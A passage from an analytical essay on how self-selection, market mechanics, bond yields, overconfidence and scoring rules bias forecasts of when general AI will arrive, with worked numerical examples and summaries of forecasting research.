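The median date can also move later just because time passes without general AI arriving. In February 2025, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If someone with exactly that forecast learned only that general AI hadn't arrived by October 2026, their new median would fall halfway through the remaining 75% of the probability. The original forecast reached that point, 62.5%, around 2033 or 2034. The median could therefore have moved three or four years later without any discouraging news about AI. The July 2026 median of October 2032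 is, if anything, a little earlier than this calculation gives.

A chart of the median alone can't separate these causes, but Metaculus could by following the same users over time, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its panel.

### What a market price averages

Markets don't count heads. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out what the price of a $1 contract means when traders disagree. In their main model, each trader tries to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to represent caution about large losses. A trader then buys

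contracts = wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

A negative answer means the trader bets against the event. The price settles where the number of contracts bought equals the number sold. This price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose eight sceptics with $100 each think there is a 10% chance of AGI by some date, while two enthusiasts with $400 each think there is a 60% chance. Each group has $800 in total, so the price is halfway between their beliefs, at 35 cents. At that price, each enthusiast wants to buy about 440 contracts and each sceptic wants to sell about 110, so both sides total roughly 880. The average belief across the ten traders is only 20%.

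This is the survey formula again, with wealth in place of the probability of responding:

price − average belief = Cov(wealth, belief) ÷ average wealth

In the example, dividing the covariance of 24 by the average wealth of $160 gives the gap of 15 percentage points. If rich and poor traders held the same mix of beliefs, the gap would be zero. The formula covers only people who trade, so a market can have a second bias if people who don't trade hold different beliefs.

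The result depends on how cautious the traders are. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders care only about expected profit and put their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At a price of 30 cents, 30% of traders believe the chance is above 30% and the rest believe it is below.

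If the 30% think the chance is barely above 30% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average belief is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the 30% are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just under 30%, the average is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. A price of 30 cents is therefore compatible with almost any average between 9% and 51%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider this an extreme case. With more realistic levels of caution, and beliefs that spanned about ten percentage points, the price in their model was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. But the gap grew as beliefs became more spread out, and they accept that the price may not stay close to the average when traders fall into two opposed camps. Beliefs about AGI vary very widely, so they are a harder case than the election on which Wolfers and Zitzewitz tested their model.

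### Can a few informed traders correct the rest?

Economists have long argued that a market can be accurate even if most of its traders are biased, because better-informed traders profit by correcting the price. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, had unusually good data on this from a small market they ran at the University of Iowa on the 1988 presidential election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis. Each share paid $2.50 times the candidate's fraction of the vote, so its price was a forecast of that fraction.

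The 192 traders were volunteers from the university and invested $4,967 in total. They were more Republican than voters nationally (46% compared with 31%), better educated and more often male. They were also biased towards the candidate they preferred, and tended to buy his shares. After the third debate, 80% of Dukakis's supporters thought Dukakis had won it, compared with 22% of Bush's supporters. Even so, the market's forecast of Bush's winning margin was wrong by less than one percentage point.

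Forsythe and colleagues attribute the market's success to 22 "marginal traders", who regularly posted offers close to the market price in the final three weeks. These traders invested $56 on average, compared with $21 for the others, and earned a median annualised return of 9.6%, compared with zero for the others. They showed no sign of favouring their own candidate when they traded. The market therefore seems to have worked because these traders set the price, even though its membership was unrepresentative.

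Their higher returns don't prove better judgement. Traders who post offers and wait for others to accept them tend to do better than those who accept existing offers, because they get better prices. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found that on Kalshi, a large American prediction market, the average return was −9.6% for traders who posted offers and −31.5% for those who accepted them. Some of the Iowa traders' profit may also have come from posting offers.

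Correcting a price can also take a lot of money. In the example with ten traders, suppose a newcomer knows that the true chance is 10%. If the newcomer is as cautious as the others, they would need $6,400 to move the price from 35 cents to 15, four times the other traders' combined wealth. A bolder trader could do it with less, but would lose more if the event happened.

Repeated contracts would help, because they move money towards the people who were right. If the event in the example doesn't happen, each enthusiast's $400 falls to about $246 and each sceptic's $100 rises to about $138. A second contract on a similar event, with the same beliefs, would then trade at 25 cents instead of 35. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention this process as a reason a wealth-weighted average may be more accurate than a simple one. But a contract on AGI by 2036 may not pay out until 2036, and until then it moves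 no money from traders who are wrong to those who are right. Traders could gain or lose money on other AI contracts in the meantime, but skill at predicting next month's model releases may not carry over to AGI.

### Why sceptics stay out of long contracts

The Iowa market lasted five months, whereas an AGI contract may tie up traders' money for ten years.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years costs 5 cents, and the opposite side, "No", costs 95 cents. A trader who is certain that AGI won't arrive can buy "No" and make 5 cents, a gain of about 5% over the decade. The same money in an account that pays 4% a year would grow by 48%. The trader would do better to put the money in the account, even if the contract's price is much too high.

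At 4% interest, someone who is certain that AGI won't arrive should pay at most about 68 cents for "No", so even they have no reason to bet against it and hold to the end unless "Yes" is above 32 cents. Interest deters enthusiasts much less, because "Yes" ties up so little money. At 5 cents, it is worth buying for anyone who puts the chance of AGI above about 7.4%. The price itself therefore creates a selection effect by attracting enthusiasts and discouraging sceptics.

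A sceptic could sell early, but would profit only if other people changed their minds. If the price of "Yes" fell from 5 cents to 2 within a year, the "No" side would gain about 3%, still less than the account would have paid.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 markets. They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before a contract ended but significantly biased for events further away, with unlikely events priced too high and likely ones too low. They attribute the bias to the cost of having money tied up until the contract ends. When a contract trades near 50 cents, both sides tie up similar amounts, so the bias is smallest there.

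Kalshi and its largest rival, Polymarket, have started paying interest on open positions. If an exchange pays the same 4% as the outside account, a "No" contract bought at 95 cents returns about 53% over ten years, compared with 48% in the account. The sceptic would gain about a third of a percentage point a year by buying, which is little compensation for the risk that AGI does arrive, that the exchange closes, or that it stops paying interest.

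### Long shots and thin markets

Low-priced contracts can be overpriced even when they are about to close. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each closed. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

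A small error in probability can cause a large loss on a cheap contract. If contracts that cost 5 cents pay out 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of their money before fees, although the price is only two percentage points too high. On a contract about AGI by the end of next year, the same error could make a 3% chance look like 5%.

Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the same pattern in all five, including the busiest. It was weaker in 2025 than in 2024, so traders may be learning. The researchers can reproduce the pattern with a model in which people disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. People in the model choose whether to make offers or accept existing ones based on their beliefs, and those with the most extreme views accept because they don't want to risk missing the trade. Self-selection therefore affects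 people's role in a trade as well as whether they enter the market.

These contracts covered subjects such as the weather, elections and film awards, and most were open for only a few days. They show that a busy market with real money can misprice unlikely events, but they don't show how far off the price of an AGI contract is.

AGI markets can be far smaller than this. On Manifold, a website where people trade with play money, the market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question. It showed an expected year of about 2036, apparently based on only 23 traders and a total volume of 12,000 units of play money. With so few people, one confident trader could move the date by years.

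Manifold's 2036 date is an average over all the years up to 2100, whereas the Metaculus figure is a median, so the gap between them shouldn't be read as three or four years of disagreement. If traders moved 10% of the probability from 2040 to 2090, Manifold's average would move five years later, while a median in the early 2030s wouldn't change.

### Markets compared with asking people

If markets corrected for who takes part, they should be more accurate than polls of similar people. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme on political forecasting. More than 2,400 volunteers were randomly assigned either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Had the volunteers chosen for themselves, any difference in accuracy could have come from better forecasters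 preferring one format.

Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the probabilities stated in polls. The researchers then gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and adjusted the averages to correct for excessive caution. With these changes, the team polls were more accurate than the markets, with the largest advantage early in long-running questions.

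*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods using the same people. Before each trade, traders had to state how likely they thought the event was, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers combined these estimates using similar methods, the results were at least as accurate as the market prices. Combining the estimates with the prices was more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders knew things that the prices did not fully reflect.

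Both studies provide better evidence for weighting forecasts carefully than for using markets. Neither shows that a market removes the effects of self-selection, because all the participants had volunteered to forecast politics. The improved polls also relied partly on forecasters' track records, which nobody has for AGI.

### Bond yields and traders who never joined

One way around the problem is to look at the bond market, where pension funds, insurers and governments invest to save and manage risk, not out of interest in AI. If they expected AI to transform the economy soon, that should affect the interest rates they accept.

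In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates to infer whether investors expect transformative AI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.) If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either expectation should therefore raise long-term real rates. They concluded that rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

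A simple version of the theory, for people with the same logarithmic preferences as the traders above, is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 20% a year after 15 years, growth over the next 30 years would average 11%, so the yield on a 30-year bond should be about 12%. Yields at the time were far lower.

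But few people are certain about AI, and a moderate probability of a growth boom has a surprisingly small effect on the yield. A bond's price averages its value across possible futures, and the ordinary future dominates that average because the bond is worth much more to its owner there. The table shows the 30-year yield in the same example for different probabilities of the boom.

| Probability that the boom begins in 15 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
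|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

In this example, a 20% chance of the largest economic change in history adds only 0.7 percentage points. Ordinary events have larger effects. In 2022, the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than two points as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. So low yields are good evidence that investors as a whole aren't confident of an early transformation, but they do little to rule out a 20% chance of it.

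The growth in the formula is the growth bondholders expect in their own consumption. If they think AI will make a few company owners rich and put other people out of work, many of them may save more, which would lower interest rates. But companies that borrow heavily to build data centres could raise rates even if no lender expects AGI.

Another objection is that informed people may be unable to correct bond prices. Someone who expects AGI soon can bet on higher rates by borrowing long-term at today's rates. But if they are right, the bet may pay off when everyone is already rich, or when nobody is alive to use the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish partly answer this by arguing that traders needn't wait for AGI, because they would profit as soon as other investors came to share their view. Until then, however, they would have to keep paying for the bet, and the market is so large that one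 fund has little effect on the price.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in US bond yields, rather than their level, around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

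That result is hard to turn into a timeline. Prices respond to the difference between a release and what investors expected, so yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected an even better one. Those two years also had few major releases, and other economic news moved yields in the same weeks. Even if the fall was entirely due to AI, it shows only which way bond investors changed their minds, and a wide range of AGI dates would fit it.

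## Are people who volunteer to forecast more overconfident?

Prediction markets give extra influence to traders with extreme beliefs. When a contract on AGI costs 30 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 80% buys two and a half times as many contracts as a trader with the same wealth and risk tolerance who puts it at 50%. If overconfident people are also more likely to start trading, they distort the price both by being overrepresented and by betting more. Surveys and open platforms don't let people bet more, but they could still attract too many overconfident people.

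### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three things that researchers call overconfidence. People can overrate their performance, like a student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three. They can overrate their rank, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. Or they can be too sure that they know the answer. Researchers usually test for this by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true number less than half the time.

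Overly narrow ranges matter most for an AI timeline, because a range is a claim about the date itself. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that contains the truth only half the time should be about 2.4 times as wide. A forecaster with that record who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within a particular 20-year period should widen the period to about 49 years.

Narrow ranges most distort the probabilities of very early and very late dates. Suppose two forecasters both give 2045 as their median date for AGI, but one's forecast has a standard deviation of 15 years and the other's has a standard deviation of five. The first gives a 16% chance of AGI before 2030, and the second gives about 0.1%. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI in the 2020s would get opposite advice from the two forecasters.

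Overrating one's rank affects a timeline less directly, by influencing who takes part. People who do it also aren't necessarily overconfident in the other ways. Li (2024) found that people who overrated their score or rank on one task, such as forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles or guessing weights, didn't reliably do so on others. The tendency to be too sure of an answer may be more stable, depending on how researchers measure it. So even if volunteers overrate their rank, their forecast ranges may be no narrower than anyone else's.

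### A game about entering a market

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) studied volunteers with a game in which 12 to 16 people repeatedly decided whether to enter a market. At the start of each round, every player had $10 and learned how many entrants the market could support (two, four, six or eight). Players who stayed out kept their $10, while those who entered won or lost money according to their rank. For example, in a market with room for two, the top entrant won $33, the second won $17, and every other entrant lost $10. If seven people entered that market, their total winnings equalled their total losses.

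Ranks were random in 12 of the rounds. In the other 12, they depended on how well the players did at puzzles or at a quiz about sports and current events. Players didn't learn their ranks until all the rounds were over. Since everyone played both, a general taste for risk couldn't explain any difference between the two kinds of round.

The researchers also varied how they recruited people. Some players answered an ordinary invitation to earn money in an experiment, while others answered one that said their pay would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events, and that very good players might earn a considerable sum. The table shows the entrants' average combined profit per round. The last column is calculated from those profits, since each entrant beyond the market's capacity costs the group $10.

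| Invitation | Profit when chance decided | Profit when skill decided | Extra entrants when skill decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $19.79 | $10.83 | about 0.9 |
| Mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 | about 2.7 |

The people who had volunteered for a test of skill therefore lost money as a group when skill decided the ranks. Camerer and Lovallo paid players to forecast how many others would enter, and the forecasts imply that players expected the other entrants to lose money but expected to profit themselves, so they didn't lose by underestimating the number of entrants. They seem to have overlooked that the other players had also volunteered for a test of skill. Somebody who knows more about sports than most of their friends may be only average among people who volunteered because they know about sports.

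A tournament on AI could have the same problem. It would attract people who follow AI more closely than their colleagues do, and they might forget that the other entrants also follow it closely.

However, the result may not be robust. Six of the original eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. Among people whose invitation mentioned skill, entrants made $33.33 a round when chance decided and $28.54 when skill did. The gap was about $5, compared with $27 in the original experiment, and wasn't significantly larger than the gap of about $1.50 among people who received the ordinary invitation.

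Women who answered the skill invitation entered less often than women who answered the ordinary one, which was sensible because they did worse on the sports quiz than the men who answered the skill invitation. In a second experiment, Danková and Servátka replaced the quiz with addition problems, and the skill invitation had no effect on entry. The effect may depend on the task and on who takes part. About nine-tenths of the authors whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey were men, so in that respect AI researchers are more like the original players than the players in New Zealand.

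### Easy contests attract too many people

Other experiments suggest that whether people overestimate how they rank against others depends on how hard the task feels. *Overconfidence and underconfidence* (Moore and Cain, 2007) found that too many people entered contests when the task was easy and too few when it was hard.

They explain this without assuming that anyone is vain. Suppose everyone expects to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everyone gets two. A player senses she did badly, so she might guess she got three. She knows even less about how the others did, so she might guess they got four. She has overrated her score but underrated her rank. If the quiz had been easy and everyone had got eight, she might have guessed seven for herself and six for the others, underrating her score and overrating her rank.

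In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) gave 160 people one easy quiz and one hard one, then asked them to choose which to compete on. Each group of 40 people had a $90 prize for one quiz and a $45 prize for the other. A lottery decided who won each prize, and entrants who ranked higher got more tickets.

The easy contest attracted 107 people. Given everyone's scores and choices, the expected winnings of those 107 averaged $2.52, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard contest. Of the 107, 74 would have had better prospects in the hard contest, while only 11 of the other 53 would have had better prospects in the easy one. Players had largely foreseen the crowd, expecting 59% of people to choose the easy contest. The size of the prize made little difference, as the easy contest attracted 70% of players when it carried the larger prize and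 64% when it carried the smaller one.

These experiments lead to different predictions about AI forecasting. If Camerer and Lovallo are right, any contest that advertises a reward for skill will attract too many people who overrate their rank. If Moore and Cain are right, the effect depends on how easy the question seems. Someone who follows the news may find it easy to forecast whether a company will release a new model by June, so that question should attract many people who wrongly expect to beat the others. Forecasting when AGI will arrive feels much harder, so most people would probably assume that others know better and stay away. Those who do forecast it would be the minority who think they are unusually good at it, and some of them may be right.

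About 1,900 people have answered the harder Metaculus AGI question, so its difficulty hasn't kept everyone away. But they risk no money and may not receive a score for years, whereas players in these experiments gave something up when they chose the wrong contest.

### Are most entrants overconfident?

Surveys of people who have already entered a market seem to show extreme overconfidence. Cain and colleagues cite interviews with almost 3,000 entrepreneurs, of whom 81% put their own chance of success at at least 70% and a third put it at 100%. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had at least a 70% chance.

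This doesn't show that overconfidence led them to start a business. They may have become more confident afterwards, for instance because they had to persuade investors and staff. Even if overconfidence does encourage people to enter, most entrants may still not be overconfident. Suppose 20 people in 100 are overconfident and 30% of them enter, compared with 20% of everyone else. Six overconfident people and 16 others enter, so only 27% of the entrants are overconfident. The economists Chwolka and Raith prove this point formally. They also show that overconfidence in one's forecasting ability can make a person more likely to enter a market, make them less likely to, or have no effect.

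### Pundits, analysts and tournament volunteers

People who forecast in public provide more realistic evidence. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared the forecasts of 284 experts on politics and economics with what happened. Experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Journalists may prefer guests who sound certain, or experts may become more certain as they become famous. Either way, someone who learns about AI timelines from interviews is probably hearing from experts who are more overconfident than their profession as a whole.

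Stock analysts choose which companies to cover. McNichols and O'Brien (1997) found that analysts gave better ratings to companies they had just started covering than to those they already covered, and worse ratings to companies they were about to drop. Analysts therefore seem to start covering companies they view favorably and stay silent about those they don't. People who expect AGI soon may likewise be more likely to publish a date than people who expect it later.

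This kind of selection can also make a group look more certain than its members are. Suppose ten analysts expect a company's profits to grow by 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and only the five most optimistic publish. Each analyst might give a suitably wide range around their estimate, but the published estimates run only from 6% to 10%. Investors who measure uncertainty by the spread of these estimates will be overconfident even if none of the analysts is. The close agreement on AGI dates at the summit on existential risk could likewise have arisen because people who disagreed weren't there.

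Volunteers can also be well calibrated. Moore and colleagues (2017) studied three years of forecasts by volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, as when someone is 80% sure of a set of predictions and gets 77% of them right. This overconfidence was greatest among the most confident forecasts, and training reduced it.

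These volunteers were therefore far less overconfident than people who give ranges for the length of the Nile. But they had advantages that most AI forecasters lack. Their questions usually resolved within months, so they could learn from their mistakes, and some of them received training. Forecasters who did badly may also have lost interest and left. Without data on people who declined to join, the study can't show whether volunteers were more or less overconfident than everyone else.

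The question format may also matter. The volunteers mostly gave probabilities for events, but forecasting an AGI date requires a range or a whole probability distribution. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people know their knowledge is limited but don't know how much to widen their distributions to account for it. The same volunteers could therefore be well calibrated about elections but far too certain about dates. Moore and Healy add that some ways of asking produce narrower ranges than others, though none of those they reviewed made ranges too wide. Comparing two groups' confidence fairly therefore requires asking both in the same way. A later section covers how forecasters' ranges have fared on AI questions that have already resolved.

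### How prizes reward extreme forecasts

People who aren't overconfident may still give extreme forecasts if the rewards favour them. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an AI model has a 20% chance of passing a test by December. The person with the best Brier score wins $1,000, and those who tie share the money. If everyone says 20%, each wins $100. But if one person says 0% instead, that person has an 80% chance of winning the whole prize. If everyone then switches to 0%, one person could say 100% and have a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth $200 on average. Once eight people say 0% and two say 100%, all ten win $100 on average and nobody gains by switching.

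All ten know the true probability, but their forecasts are as extreme as possible. The average is correct at 20%, but the median is 0%. An observer would conclude that everyone was very overconfident. If the organisers had instead paid each person according to their own Brier score, all ten would have done best by saying 20%.

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) derives a similar result for numerical forecasts, such as those of economic growth. When only the best forecast wins, contestants move away from the crowd to avoid sharing first place, and their forecasts are too spread out as a result. But forecasters who mainly want to seem well informed have a reason to stay close to what people already expect. Incentives could therefore push a tournament entrant towards an unusual AGI date and a professor towards a conventional one, even if both privately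 expect the same date.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much a forecaster could gain by being dishonest. They imagined someone who knows the exact probabilities and competes with 30 others on five questions with numerical answers, under the scoring rule that Metaculus used at the time. If this forecaster answers honestly, their chance of finishing in the top three is 13.5%, not much better than an average player's 10%. The chance rises to 16.2% if they distort one answer and to 17.3% if they distort two. The incentive to distort a single answer is much weaker in tournaments with about ten or more questions, because one lucky guess matters less.

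Luck can decide who wins even when everyone is honest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the statistician David Aldous (2019) considers a tournament of 100 questions, each with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total score of exactly 25 (lower is better). Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, but their score varies enough to give them about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If there are enough such people, one of them will probably win.

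Aldous then simulated a more realistic tournament with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The most accurate contestants made almost identical forecasts and so scored almost the same, while some of the less accurate ones happened to err in the right direction on most questions. The best contestants won more often when even they made errors of at least several points, but still less often than one might expect.

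The simulation assumes that contestants make independent mistakes, but real forecasters often make the same ones, as Aldous acknowledges. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters also stayed accurate on hundreds of further questions after researchers selected them, which luck can't explain. But someone who has won a single AI tournament may be bold and lucky rather than skilled.

### Rules that affect who answers

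Scoring rules can also select people by their confidence. Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasters who want a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even if they know the true probabilities. For example, someone with an average of 0.09 should answer only if they think the chance is below 10% or above 90%. If a platform asks whether AGI will arrive by 2035, a forecaster with that average who thinks the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 and skips the question, while one who thinks it is 2% expects about 0.02 and answers. The platform would collect extreme forecasts because people with moderate views have a reason not to answer.

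Platforms that add up points instead of averaging them can have the opposite effect. Sempere and Lawsen argue that under the Metaculus system of the time, users could climb the rankings by copying the community's forecast on as many questions as possible. Such users would add no information, but they would make the community's forecast slower to change.

Another rule encouraged people to overstate the chance that something would happen soon. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged a person's score over the time a question was open and multiplied it by the share of that time in which they had a forecast. The first few days therefore determined the whole score if a question resolved early, but very little of it if the question stayed open for a year. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen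 during the year. A forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% during those two weeks.

Questions about whether AI will reach some milestone by a certain date can often resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. A highly ranked forecaster on another site wrote about a similar question, on whether the US government would sue a large technology company. He noted that a "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" would come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his forecasts. His probability may have been too high, but because of this incentive rather than overconfidence.

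### Joiners and decliners on AI questions

None of the AI surveys, panels or platforms described so far has compared the confidence of people who joined with that of people who declined. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute compared traits such as gender and experience. Müller and Bostrom obtained dates from three people who had first ignored their survey, but three dates can't show whether non-respondents are more or less certain than respondents.

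Researchers could fill this gap by measuring confidence before they invite anyone to forecast. They could pay a broad group of AI researchers to give 90% ranges for 20 quantities that will be known within a year, such as the top score on a benchmark or the price of a computer chip. They would then invite everyone to join an AI forecasting tournament, offering a flat fee to a randomly chosen half and a chance at a single large prize to the rest. If the ranges from those who accepted missed the true values more often than the ranges from those who declined, volunteers would be more overconfident. If this happened only in the half offered the prize, the prize would be attracting overconfident people.

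Asking the volunteers for new ranges during the tournament would test how incentives affect their answers. If the ranges became more extreme among those competing for the prize but not among those receiving the fee, the prize would have changed what people said as well as who took part. The quantities would have to be as unrelated as possible, because one surprising year for AI could make almost everyone's ranges miss at once.

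## When does free choice make a crowd more accurate?

Self-selection can make a crowd's answers more accurate if people can judge how much they know. For example, suppose 100 people are asked a quiz question with two possible answers. Thirty of them know the subject and are right 90% of the time, while the other 70 guess and are right half the time. If everybody answers, 62% of the answers are correct on average. If 80% of the informed people but only 20% of the guessers choose to answer, the crowd shrinks to 24 informed people and 14 guessers, and about 75% of their answers are correct on average.

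The non-response formula from the surveys gives the same result, with accuracy in place of dates:

gain in accuracy = Cov(p, accuracy) ÷ p̄ = 0.0504 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 13 percentage points

Letting people choose whether to answer can make a crowd more accurate on a quiz if those who are more likely to be right are also more willing to answer. It can also bias a survey, when willingness to answer is linked to holding a particular opinion.

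Overconfident people can still choose well which questions to answer. Someone who feels 95% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time, and 75% sure of answers that are right 55% of the time, is overconfident about both but can still skip the questions they are more likely to get wrong.

### Experiments on choosing questions

*Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) describes experiments that Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers first published in 2018. They recruited people online to answer general-knowledge questions, such as whether the highest man-made temperature is above or below 1 million °C. Each participant saw 100 questions in blocks of 20. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to choose five questions to answer in each block or to answer five selected at random. A second experiment added a group who could answer as many questions as they liked, and who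 chose 44 on average.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people with assigned questions and the second is for people who chose.

| Questions and amount of choice | Individuals' answers correct | Share correct, averaged over questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, five per block | 67% → 86% | 67% → 79% | 73% → 82.5% |
| Hard, five per block | 49% → 54% | 49% → 57% | 46% → 58.5% |
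| Easy, five per block (second experiment) | 69% → 84% | 69% → 74% | 78.5% → 76% |
| Easy, any number (second experiment) | 69% → 83% | 69% → 76% | 78.5% → 82% |

In the first row, individuals who chose their own questions did 19 points better, partly because they picked questions that were easy for everyone. Giving every question equal weight removes much of the effect of easy questions and leaves a gain of 12 points, which better measures how well people judge which questions they can answer. Participants were also more likely to pick a question if they found it easier than other people did.

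The majority answers improved less reliably. In the second experiment, the statistical tests favoured no difference in majority accuracy for either amount of choice. Guesses tend to cancel out in a majority vote, so removing them improves a crowd's accuracy less than it improves individual accuracy. Choice also meant that seven of the 100 easy questions went unanswered in the groups limited to five per block. The researchers scored those questions as half right.

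In later experiments, Bennett mixed six questions that had no correct answer into 94 ordinary ones. Whether people skipped the impossible questions was a better predictor of their contribution to the crowd's accuracy than their own accuracy was.

When people forecast real events, their choice of questions also seems to be informative. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended a statistical model of forecasting ability to use people's choice of questions as well as their forecasts. The choices added information about ability beyond what the forecasts provided. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions, which helps a crowd because they then supply more of its forecasts. But they may answer more because they have more time or enthusiasm, so the result doesn't show that people pick the questions they know most about.

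Free choice had a clearer drawback in a tournament on world events that Bennett helped to run. Each week, about 600 paid workers made five forecasts each. After seven weeks, 54% of their forecasts were on a quarter of the 111 questions, and many questions had as few as five forecasters even after a week. Much of the effort on the popular questions was wasted. When Bennett randomly deleted half of the forecasts to cap each question at 75, the average Brier score worsened only from 0.378 to 0.381 (on this tournament's scale of 0 to 2). However, only 18 questions had known outcomes by then.

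The team then let people choose new questions only from the ten with the fewest forecasters. The team's score was 0.040 worse than a control group's before the change and 0.026 better afterwards. A statistical test was inconclusive about whether the improvement was real or due to chance, and the questions had changed as well as the rule. Bennett suggests that choice may help less in forecasting than in quizzes because forecasters research a question after picking it, so what they know when they choose may not predict how well they will do.

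### Scores that reward easy questions

Free choice also makes it harder to identify good forecasters. *An IRT forecasting model* warns that people's average Brier scores usually overstate their expertise when they pick events that seem easy to predict.

Ana and Ben are two hypothetical forecasters. Ana answers only questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening. The crowd forecasts 5%, while Ana forecasts 15%. Ben answers questions the crowd knows nothing about, so the crowd forecasts 50%. He has done enough research to know which half of these events have an 80% chance and which half have a 20% chance, and he forecasts those probabilities.

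| | Expected Brier score | Crowd's score on the same questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.0575 | 0.0475 | 0.01 worse |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 better |

Ana's raw score is almost three times as good as Ben's, although she makes the crowd's forecasts worse and he improves them. Subtracting the crowd's score on the same questions from each of their scores correctly ranks Ben above Ana. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) also divides by the spread of scores on each question, so that a few questions with widely varying scores don't dominate the ranking.

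People choose when to forecast as well as what to forecast. Someone who joins a question the day before it closes can get an excellent raw score by reading the news. Good Judgment Open compares a person's score with the median user's only on days when that person had a forecast, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compare each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts, each from a different person.

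Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd also gives them a reason to skip some questions they know the answer to. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, saying 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so answering this question would worsen their average. Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this problem, but it rewards people who copy the crowd.

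Skill at judging unlikely events has little effect on scores under either system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% events scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10. A leaderboard is therefore a poor way to find people who can tell whether AGI next year has a 1% or a 5% chance.

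### Choosing forecasters by their record

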